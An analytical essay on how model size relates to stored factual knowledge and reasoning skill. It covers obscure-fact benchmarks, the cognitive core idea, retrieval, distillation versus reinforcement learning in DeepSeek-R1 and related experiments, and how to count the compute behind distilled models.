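Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model could in principle hold all of it. A 3-billion-parameter model could hold between 43% and 77% of it.

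Real models fall well short of this, partly because they also use parameters for grammar and reasoning. A model also needs to see each fact about 1,000 times in training to reach 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 sightings its capacity halves. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text cut a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when it saw each useful fact 100 times, and by a factor of 1.3 when it saw each one 1,000 times.

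Filtering should therefore help a small model hold more facts as well as learn skills. Putting the same marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, also cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

### Testing real models on obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, built a test of how much factual knowledge real models hold. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from publication records. A typical hard question asks for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and one example of their work.

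Six landmark models of increasing size define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion does not. None of the six landmarks, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the tier 7 questions correctly. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, and refusals and wrong answers both score zero.

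Li ran the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.24,

where N is the size in billions of parameters. (The 0.24 follows from his published size estimates.) Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. On this line a 3-billion-parameter model answers about 32% of the questions and a 1-trillion-parameter model about 72%. Size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number active for each token, which suggests that these models spread facts across all their experts.

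Small models could still be catching up. According to the densing law, the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months. To check whether this applies to facts, Li added the release date to the regression:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ N + b₂ t,

where t is the number of months since January 2024. He fitted it to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, so b₂ is the monthly rise in score among models of equal size. If the law held, a new model would do as well as one twice its size had done 3.5 months earlier. That gives b₂ = b₁ × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5. With b₁ at 0.149, this is about 0.013 (Li gives 0.0129), or 15 points a year.

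He found a value of 0.0013, or about 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. The data are consistent with either no improvement or slow improvement. At the top of the interval, the model size needed for a given level of recall would halve about every 14 months, a quarter of the speed of the densing law.

Li ran the same regression on developers' published scores for four well-known tests:

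| Test | Models | Share of variation explained by size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |

At a given model size, scores on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, have stayed as flat over time as scores on Li's own test, though the SimpleQA comparison covers only ten models. On GPQA Diamond, however, models of the same size gained about 24 points in a year, so they must have improved at something other than storing facts, or seen more of its questions. In the OpenThoughts experiments, distillation alone more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter student's score on GPQA Diamond. Missing facts may therefore explain only part of VibeThinker-3B's gap on that test.

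### How far to trust the flat trend

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the first version of Li's study with his code and found two serious faults. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code reset negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This favoured small models that guess a lot. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

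Bojie Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with coding agents in about four days, without any review, and had known it was premature. The revised version, still by Li alone, no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 questions. Its size estimates are still coarse, with a 90% interval extending a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so the test cannot reliably tell a 1-trillion-parameter model from a 3-trillion-parameter one.

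The flat trend held up much better than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with a separate term for each developer, then for each model family. They also tried leaving out reasoning versions of models, and the open models that had helped define the tiers. In every case the monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero, far below the densing law's prediction.

Refusals could hide some gains in factual knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall, although it may well hold as much factual knowledge. The trend uses only open models, but if the newer ones also refuse more often than older ones, it understates how much they hold.

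A flat trend also does not prove that small models have no room for more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can hold everything in Wikipedia, yet the 7-billion-parameter landmark fails every tier 3 question, and nearly half of those come from Wikidata. Developers may have had other priorities. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that pre-training on the rarest facts is worthwhile when the same parameters could store what a model learns from synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The phi-4 team faced the same choice and had to give up some reasoning gains to keep factual recall.

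### How often a fact appears in training text

Larger models mostly gain rarer facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated system checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token), they fitted

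quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. S is a stand-in for how much the training text said about the topic, which developers rarely disclose. The formula gives these values for three topics with very different amounts of literature:

| Parameters | 1.2 million works | 1,000 works | 32 works |
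|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Under this formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about 1,600 times as many works on a topic to do equally well. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on the rural dropout topic. The rounded constants give about 33 trillion, but both figures are more than 20 times the size of the largest model they tested.

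Among the papers the models recalled correctly, the median had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the 405-billion version. The smallest models filled in a template instead of recalling separate references. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

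Size and topic together explain only 60% of the variation. Some models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23 in quality, which leaves room for better training. The study is observational and covers only one kind of fact. One of its authors co-founded the company that makes the checking system, but his co-authors evaluated that system without him, and it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

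Li's results suggest that a fact has to be common itself for a model to learn it, even if its subject is famous. For the most prominent institutions and landmarks in his test, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. Text about a famous bridge nearly always contains its name but seldom the year it opened. A developer could rewrite pages to include chosen facts more often, but would have to decide in advance which facts a small model should keep.

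### The cognitive core

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that pre-training does two unrelated things, filling a model with knowledge and building the internal machinery for solving problems. He wants to keep the machinery, which he calls the cognitive core, and remove most of the knowledge.

He guessed that a core of about a billion parameters could be very good. It would detect when it could not answer a factual question from memory and look the answer up. He still expected, as in 2024, that larger models would first clean up the training text, and thought the core would probably be distilled from a much better model.

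Karpathy also thinks that knowledge hinders models, because they rely on what they have memorised and do badly on anything unlike the internet. People's poor memories, he argues, force them to learn general patterns. Patel thought a billion parameters was too many, given how fast small models had improved. Neither cited an experiment for the figure.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, had already raised two objections to an earlier version of the idea. First, reasoning may depend on background knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and generalise it only after using it many times, so a model without the examples might lack the technique too. Second, reasoning may need broad concepts that take many parameters. He cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model,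 while a larger one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He thinks knowledge is an essential part of thinking, and that an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would in effect be rather dumb. He doubts that a billion parameters is enough for more than simple tasks on a phone. He also doubts that knowledge does any harm, because he expects that remembering more would make him think better.

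Karpathy had partly met this objection in the interview, saying that a model needs a basic curriculum of knowledge because one that looked everything up could not think in its head. Mowshowitz accepts that many tasks need only a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base", so they disagree largely about how big that base needs to be. If half of a billion-parameter core stored facts at 2 bits per parameter, it would hold a billion bits, or about 21 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. That is a lot of basic knowledge, provided the training text repeats it often enough.

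In existing small models, problem-solving can be partly independent of factual recall. The phi team's model trained only on synthetic text did better at competition mathematics and worse at factual recall. The gap between the two abilities is wider in VibeThinker-3B. But mathematics requires a fairly small body of knowledge, so Goedecke's first objection should matter least there. VibeThinker's base model had also gone through ordinary pre-training before the team taught it to reason. A fair test would be to train a model on text with the esoteric facts removed, then measure its reasoning in law, medicine or history.

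### Looking facts up

Retrieval, which means searching for relevant text and adding it to the prompt, avoids the storage limit. Smith and colleagues recommend it for very rare topics, citing Mallen and colleagues' finding that models answer reliably from memory only about popular subjects. Neither Li nor Smith and colleagues gave the small models a search tool, so their results do not show how much of the gap retrieval would close.

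Putting the relevant text in a small model's prompt will probably close much of the gap with larger models on simple questions, because models use text in the prompt far more accurately than text they saw in training. Patel calculated that the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 amount to about 0.07 bits for each token it trained on, while its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, some 35 million times as much.

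Goedecke argues that retrieving a brief summary also takes orders of magnitude less compute than running a model large enough to know the answer. The saving depends on the length of the text. At two operations per parameter per token, a 3-billion-parameter model uses 3 × 10¹³ operations to read a 5,000-token page. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters uses about 6 × 10¹² to write a 100-token answer from memory. The small model uses fewer operations only if the retrieved text is shorter than about 1,000 tokens, before counting the search itself. Either way, it needs much less memory, which is what matters on a phone.

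Retrieval works only if the model can detect that it needs it, and many small models do not. On Li's three hardest tiers, 89% to 97% of the failures of Google's smaller Gemma models were confident wrong answers rather than refusals. Training can change this. The share was 98% to 99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but only 3% to 4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Karpathy wants a core to avoid confident wrong answers in this way, though a model that refuses this readily may also decline questions it could answer.

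Questions that need several facts are harder. If each search returns the right fact 95% of the time, a problem that takes ten searches has all ten facts only about 60% of the time. The model also has to know what to search for. A small model that doesn't know the name of a relevant theorem or court case will have trouble looking it up. A lookup tool can supply a museum's founding year, but it is much less useful when the model lacks the fact that would have prompted the search.

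## Whether scale is needed to find a skill or to hold it

A procedure such as addition takes far less storage than a large body of facts, so a small model that can't add probably has enough capacity for the procedure but didn't learn it in training. According to the discovery claim, a larger model has to find such a procedure first, and a small one can then learn it from the larger one.

### Representable, learnable and discoverable

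Steps 2 to 4 of the argument from small models depend on three properties that a skill can have at a given model size N:

- The skill is representable at size N if some setting of N parameters performs it.
- It is learnable at size N, from given data, if training on that data reaches such a setting.
- It is discoverable at size N if training reaches such a setting without help from a model that already has the skill.

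Every discoverable skill is learnable, and every learnable skill is representable, but the reverse is not always true in either case. If one small model performs a skill, the skill is representable at that size. Even many failed training runs don't prove that a skill isn't representable, because another method or more data might have worked. Help from a model includes its text, its probabilities and anything else that training a larger model reveals, but not textbooks or hints that people write.

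Step 2 is the claim that small models can represent hard skills, and step 3 is the claim that they did not discover those skills. Step 4 is the stronger claim that scale is necessary for discovering them. It holds only if small models would have failed even with more attempts or a better training method, and if the larger model succeeded because of its size rather than something else about it.

### Shallow networks that needed a teacher

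*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) separated finding a skill from holding it. Ba and Caruana trained networks to recognise phonemes, the units of sound in speech. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, did worse than a deep one when both learned from the correct labels. They then combined nine deep networks into a teacher and trained shallow networks to reproduce its logits. They had no extra recordings, so they reused the original 1.1 million training points without the labels.

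| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Phoneme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| Deep | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
| Deep, convolutional | 13 million | Labels | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks combined | 125 million | Labels | 18.5% |
| Shallow, 8,000 units | 12 million | The combined network's logits | 21.6% |
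| Shallow, 400,000 units | 180 million | The combined network's logits | 20.0% |

The 12-million-parameter shallow network matched the deep one when trained on a teacher's outputs. A network of that size can therefore represent a function that good, though Ba and Caruana's training methods could not find it from the labels.

The results give less support to the idea that finding a skill takes scale. Without a teacher, a shallow network with 15 times as many parameters did slightly worse, while a deep network of the original size did better, so the network's shape mattered more than its size. Ba and Caruana pointed out that the students had learned from the original recordings alone, so a better training algorithm should be able to match them without a teacher. They saw little sign that the shallow networks had run out of capacity, since the students kept improving as their teachers did.

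Their test on small photographs gave a similar result. A shallow network with one convolutional layer had an error rate of 21.8% when it learned from labels and 14.2% when it learned from a teacher that combined several networks. The teacher's own error rate was 11.0%. The student also saw a million extra images, so the teacher does not account for the whole gain. Networks without a convolutional layer did badly at every depth.

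### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for small networks inside large ones. Researchers already knew that they could delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but that the smaller network learned poorly if they trained it from scratch. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They then trained this smaller network and repeated the cycle.

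One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 weights and recognized handwritten digits. When they kept only 21% of the weights, at their original starting values, the smaller network reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full one. With only 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, it still matched the full network. But when they gave the network at 21% new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss as it had with the original values, and it ended half a percentage point less accurate. They called the small networks with lucky starting values winning tickets.

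Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets, but they did not test this. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many later studies support the basic hypothesis, and lists efficiency and scalability among the open issues.

Winning tickets learn from the same labels as the full network, but they are not discoveries in the sense defined above, because training the large network determines which weights to keep. Deleting 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 21% after seven rounds. The experiment shows that a small network can fail because it lacks a good starting point. The failure was mild on handwritten digits, however, and a harder task would better test whether small networks need that help.

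### Sparse parities

A puzzle about switches gives a precise example of the gap between holding a procedure and finding it. A light bulb is on when an odd number of k particular switches, out of n in total, are on. The other switches do nothing. A learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches matter. Theorists call this learning a sparse parity.

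Take 50 switches, of which 10 matter. A very small network can represent the rule. Let c be the number of relevant switches that are on, and let σ(x) be the function used in many neural networks, which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

bulb = σ(c) − 2σ(c − 1) + 2σ(c − 2) − … − 2σ(c − 9).

With three switches on, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the bulb is on. With four on, it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0, so the bulb is off. The formula has ten terms, so the network needs a layer of ten neurons. Including their connections to the 50 switches, the network has 521 parameters.

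Finding the rule is much harder. There are about 10.3 billion ways to choose 10 switches out of 50. Each example rules out about half of the remaining choices, so after 20 examples about 9,800 still fit. The small network can represent the rule, but 20 examples aren't enough to identify it. After 50 examples, almost certainly only the right choice fits. Finding it is still hard, because a guess with nine switches right and one wrong predicts the bulb no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell when it is close.

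Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a lower limit on what gradient-based training needs when the gradients are slightly noisy. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, near-certain success requires

r × T × m > ½ × (number of possible choices),

where r is the number of parameters, T the number of training steps and m the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the 521-parameter network needs at least 9,900 steps. A network with 1,000 neurons, or about 52,000 parameters, needs at least 99. These are minimums, and actual training may take far longer.

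The larger network finds the rule in fewer steps because it searches in parallel. If each neuron starts out connected to 25 randomly chosen switches, about one neuron in 3,100 is connected to all ten relevant ones, and such a neuron can pick them out from relatively few examples. If each neuron starts with 35 connections instead, one in 56 is connected to all ten, so a much narrower network will contain such a neuron. But by Edelman and colleagues' formula, that network needs about 21 times as many examples. Their roughly 200,000 training runs on various sizes of the puzzle were consistent with this, as wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and fewer steps.

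The limit applies to the product of parameters, steps and examples, which is roughly training compute. A small network can make up for its size with more steps, so in this puzzle finding the skill requires compute but not necessarily a large network.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested networks that were only just wide enough to represent the rule. On puzzles with up to 30 switches, of which two to four mattered, these networks often found the rule without any help. They were less reliable than wider ones and needed to see at least 16 examples per step. In most of the networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly, although measurements inside the network showed steady progress even while accuracy was flat. A developer who stopped training before the rise would wrongly conclude that the network could not learn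 the task.

The training method matters as well. If the bulb never misfires, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the relevant switches quickly, without a teacher or a large network. Gradient descent has to search because it relies on average errors over many examples.

A perfect teacher's answer about the bulb is identical to the label, so a student trained only on final answers faces the same search as before. If the teacher also writes down the running result after each relevant switch, the student can find the first relevant switch by comparing the first result with all 50 switches, the second by checking the remaining 49, and so on. That takes at most 455 comparisons instead of a search through 10.3 billion choices. With a limited training budget, the small network can then learn the rule from the written steps but not discover it from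 final answers alone. This fits the finding of Allouah and colleagues that students gained more from reasoning traces than from bare answers.

### Reinforcement learning against distillation at the same size

The most direct experiment on language models is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model taught many of the students described earlier. The company compared reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter base model with distillation into the same base model.

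DeepSeek trained the large model first. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token, and used only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the resulting model, R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek used a longer process for R1, fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand selected examples and then alternating reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning.

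To compare reinforcement learning with distillation, DeepSeek trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, with the same number of attempts per step as R1-Zero. The other trained for two or three passes over 800,000 samples written by R1, without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models.

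| Model | Parameters | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1 | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
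| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | R1's samples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | R1's samples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |

At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME 2024, 17 on LiveCodeBench, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 2.7 on MATH. The smaller distilled models are even better evidence that a small model can hold these skills. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on all four tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model beat it on both mathematics tests. A model less than a quarter of the size can therefore hold more skill in competition mathematics than the larger one learned in about five million attempts.

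DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better and takes less compute for small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This is close to the claim that scale is needed to find a skill. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

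Exploration is a possible explanation. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success to learn from. That share falls to 15% if the model succeeds 1% of the time, and to 0.16% if it succeeds 0.01% of the time. A weaker base model therefore learns nothing from most hard problems. But a developer could give it more attempts at each problem or start with easier ones, so the calculation again shows a need for compute and good training material, but not necessarily for a larger model.

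In the same report, however, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. The standard instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and GPT-4o 9.3%. On AIME 2025, the trained model scored 18.1% and the instruction-tuned one 4.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model can thus discover some of the skill, at least when its pre-training included a lot of mathematics. The other 7-billion run may have failed because its base model lacked relevant knowledge.

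### What the comparison leaves open

Both 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base, which removes one confound, but others remain. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for its smaller experiment because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training text could not include reasoning traces from such models. DeepSeek gives no such assurance for Qwen2.5-32B. If Alibaba's training text included reasoning from stronger models, the 32-billion-parameter model that scored 47% on AIME did not discover all of its skill itself, and the gap between discovery and distillation is larger than measured.

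Some of the 32-billion-parameter model's shortfall against R1-Zero may come from its lower limit on trace length rather than its size. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, and both the length of its answers and its scores then jumped. The smaller model kept the 32,768-token limit throughout.

Much of the distilled student's advantage in code probably also comes from R1's extra training stages. On LiveCodeBench, R1 beats R1-Zero by 15.9 points, although both have 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, beats the 32-billion model trained the same way by only 9.8 points, and the 32-billion student distilled from R1 beats R1-Zero by 7.2. The extra stages don't explain the student's advantage on AIME, where R1 and R1-Zero are within two points of each other and R1-Zero beats the 32-billion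 model trained the same way by 30.9.

DeepSeek also tried only one training budget at 32 billion parameters, a single run of 10,000 steps, and the flat stretches Barak and colleagues saw in training are a reason for caution about its result. The company reports that models distilled from a strong teacher consistently beat models trained directly on human-generated data, but it gives no scores for that comparison. It did not add reinforcement learning after distillation, though it expected this to raise the students' scores considerably.

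Later results have mostly raised the scores of distilled models. The 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 scored 69.0 on AIME 2024, 13.5 points above DeepSeek's own 7-billion student and 22 above the 32-billion model trained by reinforcement learning. In August 2026, the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* still relied on DeepSeek's account when it compared the two methods on R1's small students. The estimate of the gap therefore still comes largely from one developer's runs with the reinforcement learning methods of early 2025, and better reinforcement learning methods may have narrowed it.

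### Small models that learn without a teacher

Some small models learn hard skills without a larger model's help, so discovery doesn't always require scale. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million parameters, a fortieth of VibeThinker-3B's count. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to six, that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

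Cognizant, an IT services company, trained the model from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks with two guesses per task, and eight such models together solved about 80%. Training and testing one model took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At the chip's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is around 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used for phi-1.

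By the definition above, this is discovery by a very small model, since no stronger model supplied data, but its developers gave it a lot of help. They gave every cell coordinates for its row, column and grid, so the model did not have to learn that a grid has two dimensions. They recoloured, rotated, reflected and scaled the training grids, which taught the model that such changes leave the rule intact. Hand-written checks removed answers that broke a pattern shared by all the examples, such as a constant ratio between input and output size. Training the model to predict four cells at a time instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%.

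The model also trained on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not on the hidden answers. This is a legitimate way to learn a new rule, but it gave the model practice on each puzzle before the test. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, it scored about 17%. Cognizant reported these results itself, on a public set of tasks, and says the comparison with general language models is not like for like. The strongest of those models now score well above 76% on ARC-AGI-1.

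The result is a clear exception to a universal version of step 4, and Ba and Caruana's shallow networks and Barak and colleagues' narrow ones are consistent with it. In a small domain with a known structure, people can provide the guidance that a large model provides elsewhere. The result is less relevant to competition mathematics, where no one has found a similarly compact description of what the problems have in common. It is compatible with a narrower version of the discovery claim, in which scale substitutes for human insight into a task and matters most where that insight is missing. Qwen2-Math-7B's partial success is harder to reconcile with even this version, because its developers did not build the structure of AIME problems into the model.

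### Longer traces in place of more parameters

A small model might match a large one only by writing out more steps. In the switch puzzle, a network that answers in one pass needs ten neurons to combine ten switches. If it can write down the running result after each switch, each step combines two values and needs only two neurons. So a claim that a skill is representable at size N is incomplete without a limit on the compute per answer.

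R1's results show the importance of written reasoning. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. On AIME 2024, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Extra tokens help little unless a model can use them to check its work and backtrack, so training has to supply that skill first.

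R1's students did have this skill, and repeated attempts helped them a lot:

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

With 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student matches the 32-billion one and beats a single attempt by R1. Its score differs from R1's majority score by one question out of 30. But if all traces are equally long, 64 attempts by the 7-billion student take about 12 times as much compute as one attempt by R1, which uses only 37 billion parameters per token. The 1.5-billion student stays far behind even with 64 attempts.

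These figures partly support representability. A 7-billion-parameter model can hold most of the skill that AIME measures, but it relies partly on more compute for each answer. The extra attempts that Xu and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B also used compute to make up for its size. Extra compute does not always close the gap. The smallest student could not catch up by voting, and the untaught 7-billion and 16-billion models in DeepSeek's early experiments became repetitive when they wrote longer answers.

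### Whether distilled skills are narrower

Mathematics scores may also overstate how much of a teacher's ability a student acquires. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only 70% of it on AIME 2024 and 57% on LiveCodeBench. On Codeforces, a programming contest website that rates participants on a scale like the one used in chess, R1 was rated 2,029, the 32-billion student 1,691, the 7-billion student 1,189 and the 1.5-billion student 954. The 1.5-billion student scored 83.9 on MATH, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16.9 on LiveCodeBench, about half of GPT-4o's score.

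Part of the pattern comes from the tests. MATH is easier for these models, so their scores are too close to the maximum to show differences that appear on other tests. The students may also have learned less about programming because their base models were weaker at it. The two smallest Qwen students started from base models specialised in mathematics.

Factors other than size also limit the students. R1-Distill-Llama-70B has more than twice as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but it scored 70.0 on AIME 2024 against the Qwen student's 72.6, and the two scored almost the same on MATH and LiveCodeBench. The Llama student had a clear lead only on GPQA Diamond, by three points. Both were trained on the same 800,000 samples, and the choice of base model and the content of the samples probably mattered as much as size at these model sizes.

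DeepSeek published the students' results only for mathematics, code and science, so the results don't show how well the students write, follow instructions or work with long documents. A large model that discovers a skill without distillation, by practising on checkable problems, may be narrow too, and developers have to broaden it with other data. Reinforcement learning alone made R1-Zero excellent at mathematics but lowered its score on a test of following instructions to 46.6, from 58.6 for the base model. R1's later training stages raised the score to 83.3.

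If small models' skills are narrow, that weakens step 2 of the argument from small models more than step 4. A student that solves competition problems but can't use the same reasoning elsewhere has fit a smaller skill than the teacher's into its few parameters, even if the two score equally on those problems.

### An experiment to separate discovery from representation

A better experiment would start with base models that differ only in size, for example with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters. All of them would train on the same text, which would exclude any reasoning written by other models. Copies of each model would then train in one of three ways. One set would get reinforcement learning alone, with several amounts of compute up to the full amount the 100-billion-parameter model used. Another would train on that model's correct traces, and a third on human-written solutions to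 the same problems. All the copies would then be tested on new problems with a fixed amount of compute per answer.

If the 3-billion-parameter model reaches a given score by training on the large model's traces, that would show that a model of that size can hold the skill. If it also reaches that score through reinforcement learning with the large model's compute budget, then discovering the skill took more compute, not more parameters, as in the switch puzzle. If human solutions work as well as the large model's traces, the web lacked enough good examples. The strongest evidence that discovery requires scale would be if the small model's score stopped rising well below the distilled student's, whatever the budget, while the large model kept improving. Even then, it would be hard to rule out that the small model would improve suddenly with more training.

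The researchers could also train the small model on 0, 100, 10,000 or 800,000 of the large model's traces and then continue with reinforcement learning. If 100 traces on easy problems are enough for it to learn to solve hard ones by itself, the large model supplied little more than a starting point, which a person could have written. If it needs hundreds of thousands of traces on hard problems, the large model supplied the techniques.

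Researchers could test breadth by leaving a whole subject, such as combinatorics, out of the traces. R1 was weaker in combinatorics than in algebra and number theory, so a student would have room to improve through its own practice. If the student solved combinatorics problems as well as a model trained on traces for them, it would have learned a general way of reasoning. If it did well only in the subjects covered by its traces, it would have learned a collection of separate methods.

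## Counting the compute behind a distilled model

A distilled model's marginal compute, which counts only the last training stage, can be less than a ten-thousandth of its lineage compute. A developer can therefore report very different compute figures for the same model, all of them correct.

Lineage compute has four parts:

lineage compute = F + G + B + T,

where F is the compute for fine-tuning the student (the marginal compute), G for generating and filtering the teacher's text, B for pre-training the student's base model and T for training the teacher.

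### What a full account includes

The 6ND rule applies to both pre-training and fine-tuning. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters active for each token. T includes both the teacher's pre-training and its reinforcement learning.

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. G has to include the traces the developer threw away. If one trace in ten passes the filter, G is ten times the figure for the surviving traces alone.

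Neither definition includes failed and exploratory runs, but they can take more compute than the final run. If the traces were equally long and every run made the same number of passes over its data, the OpenThoughts team's roughly 1,000 experiments took about 26 times as much training compute as its final run.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy methods from the leading developers.

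The last entry is use. A developer trains a model once, but the model takes compute for every answer, roughly

compute per answer = 2 × N × tokens per attempt × attempts.

### The 60,000-fold claim

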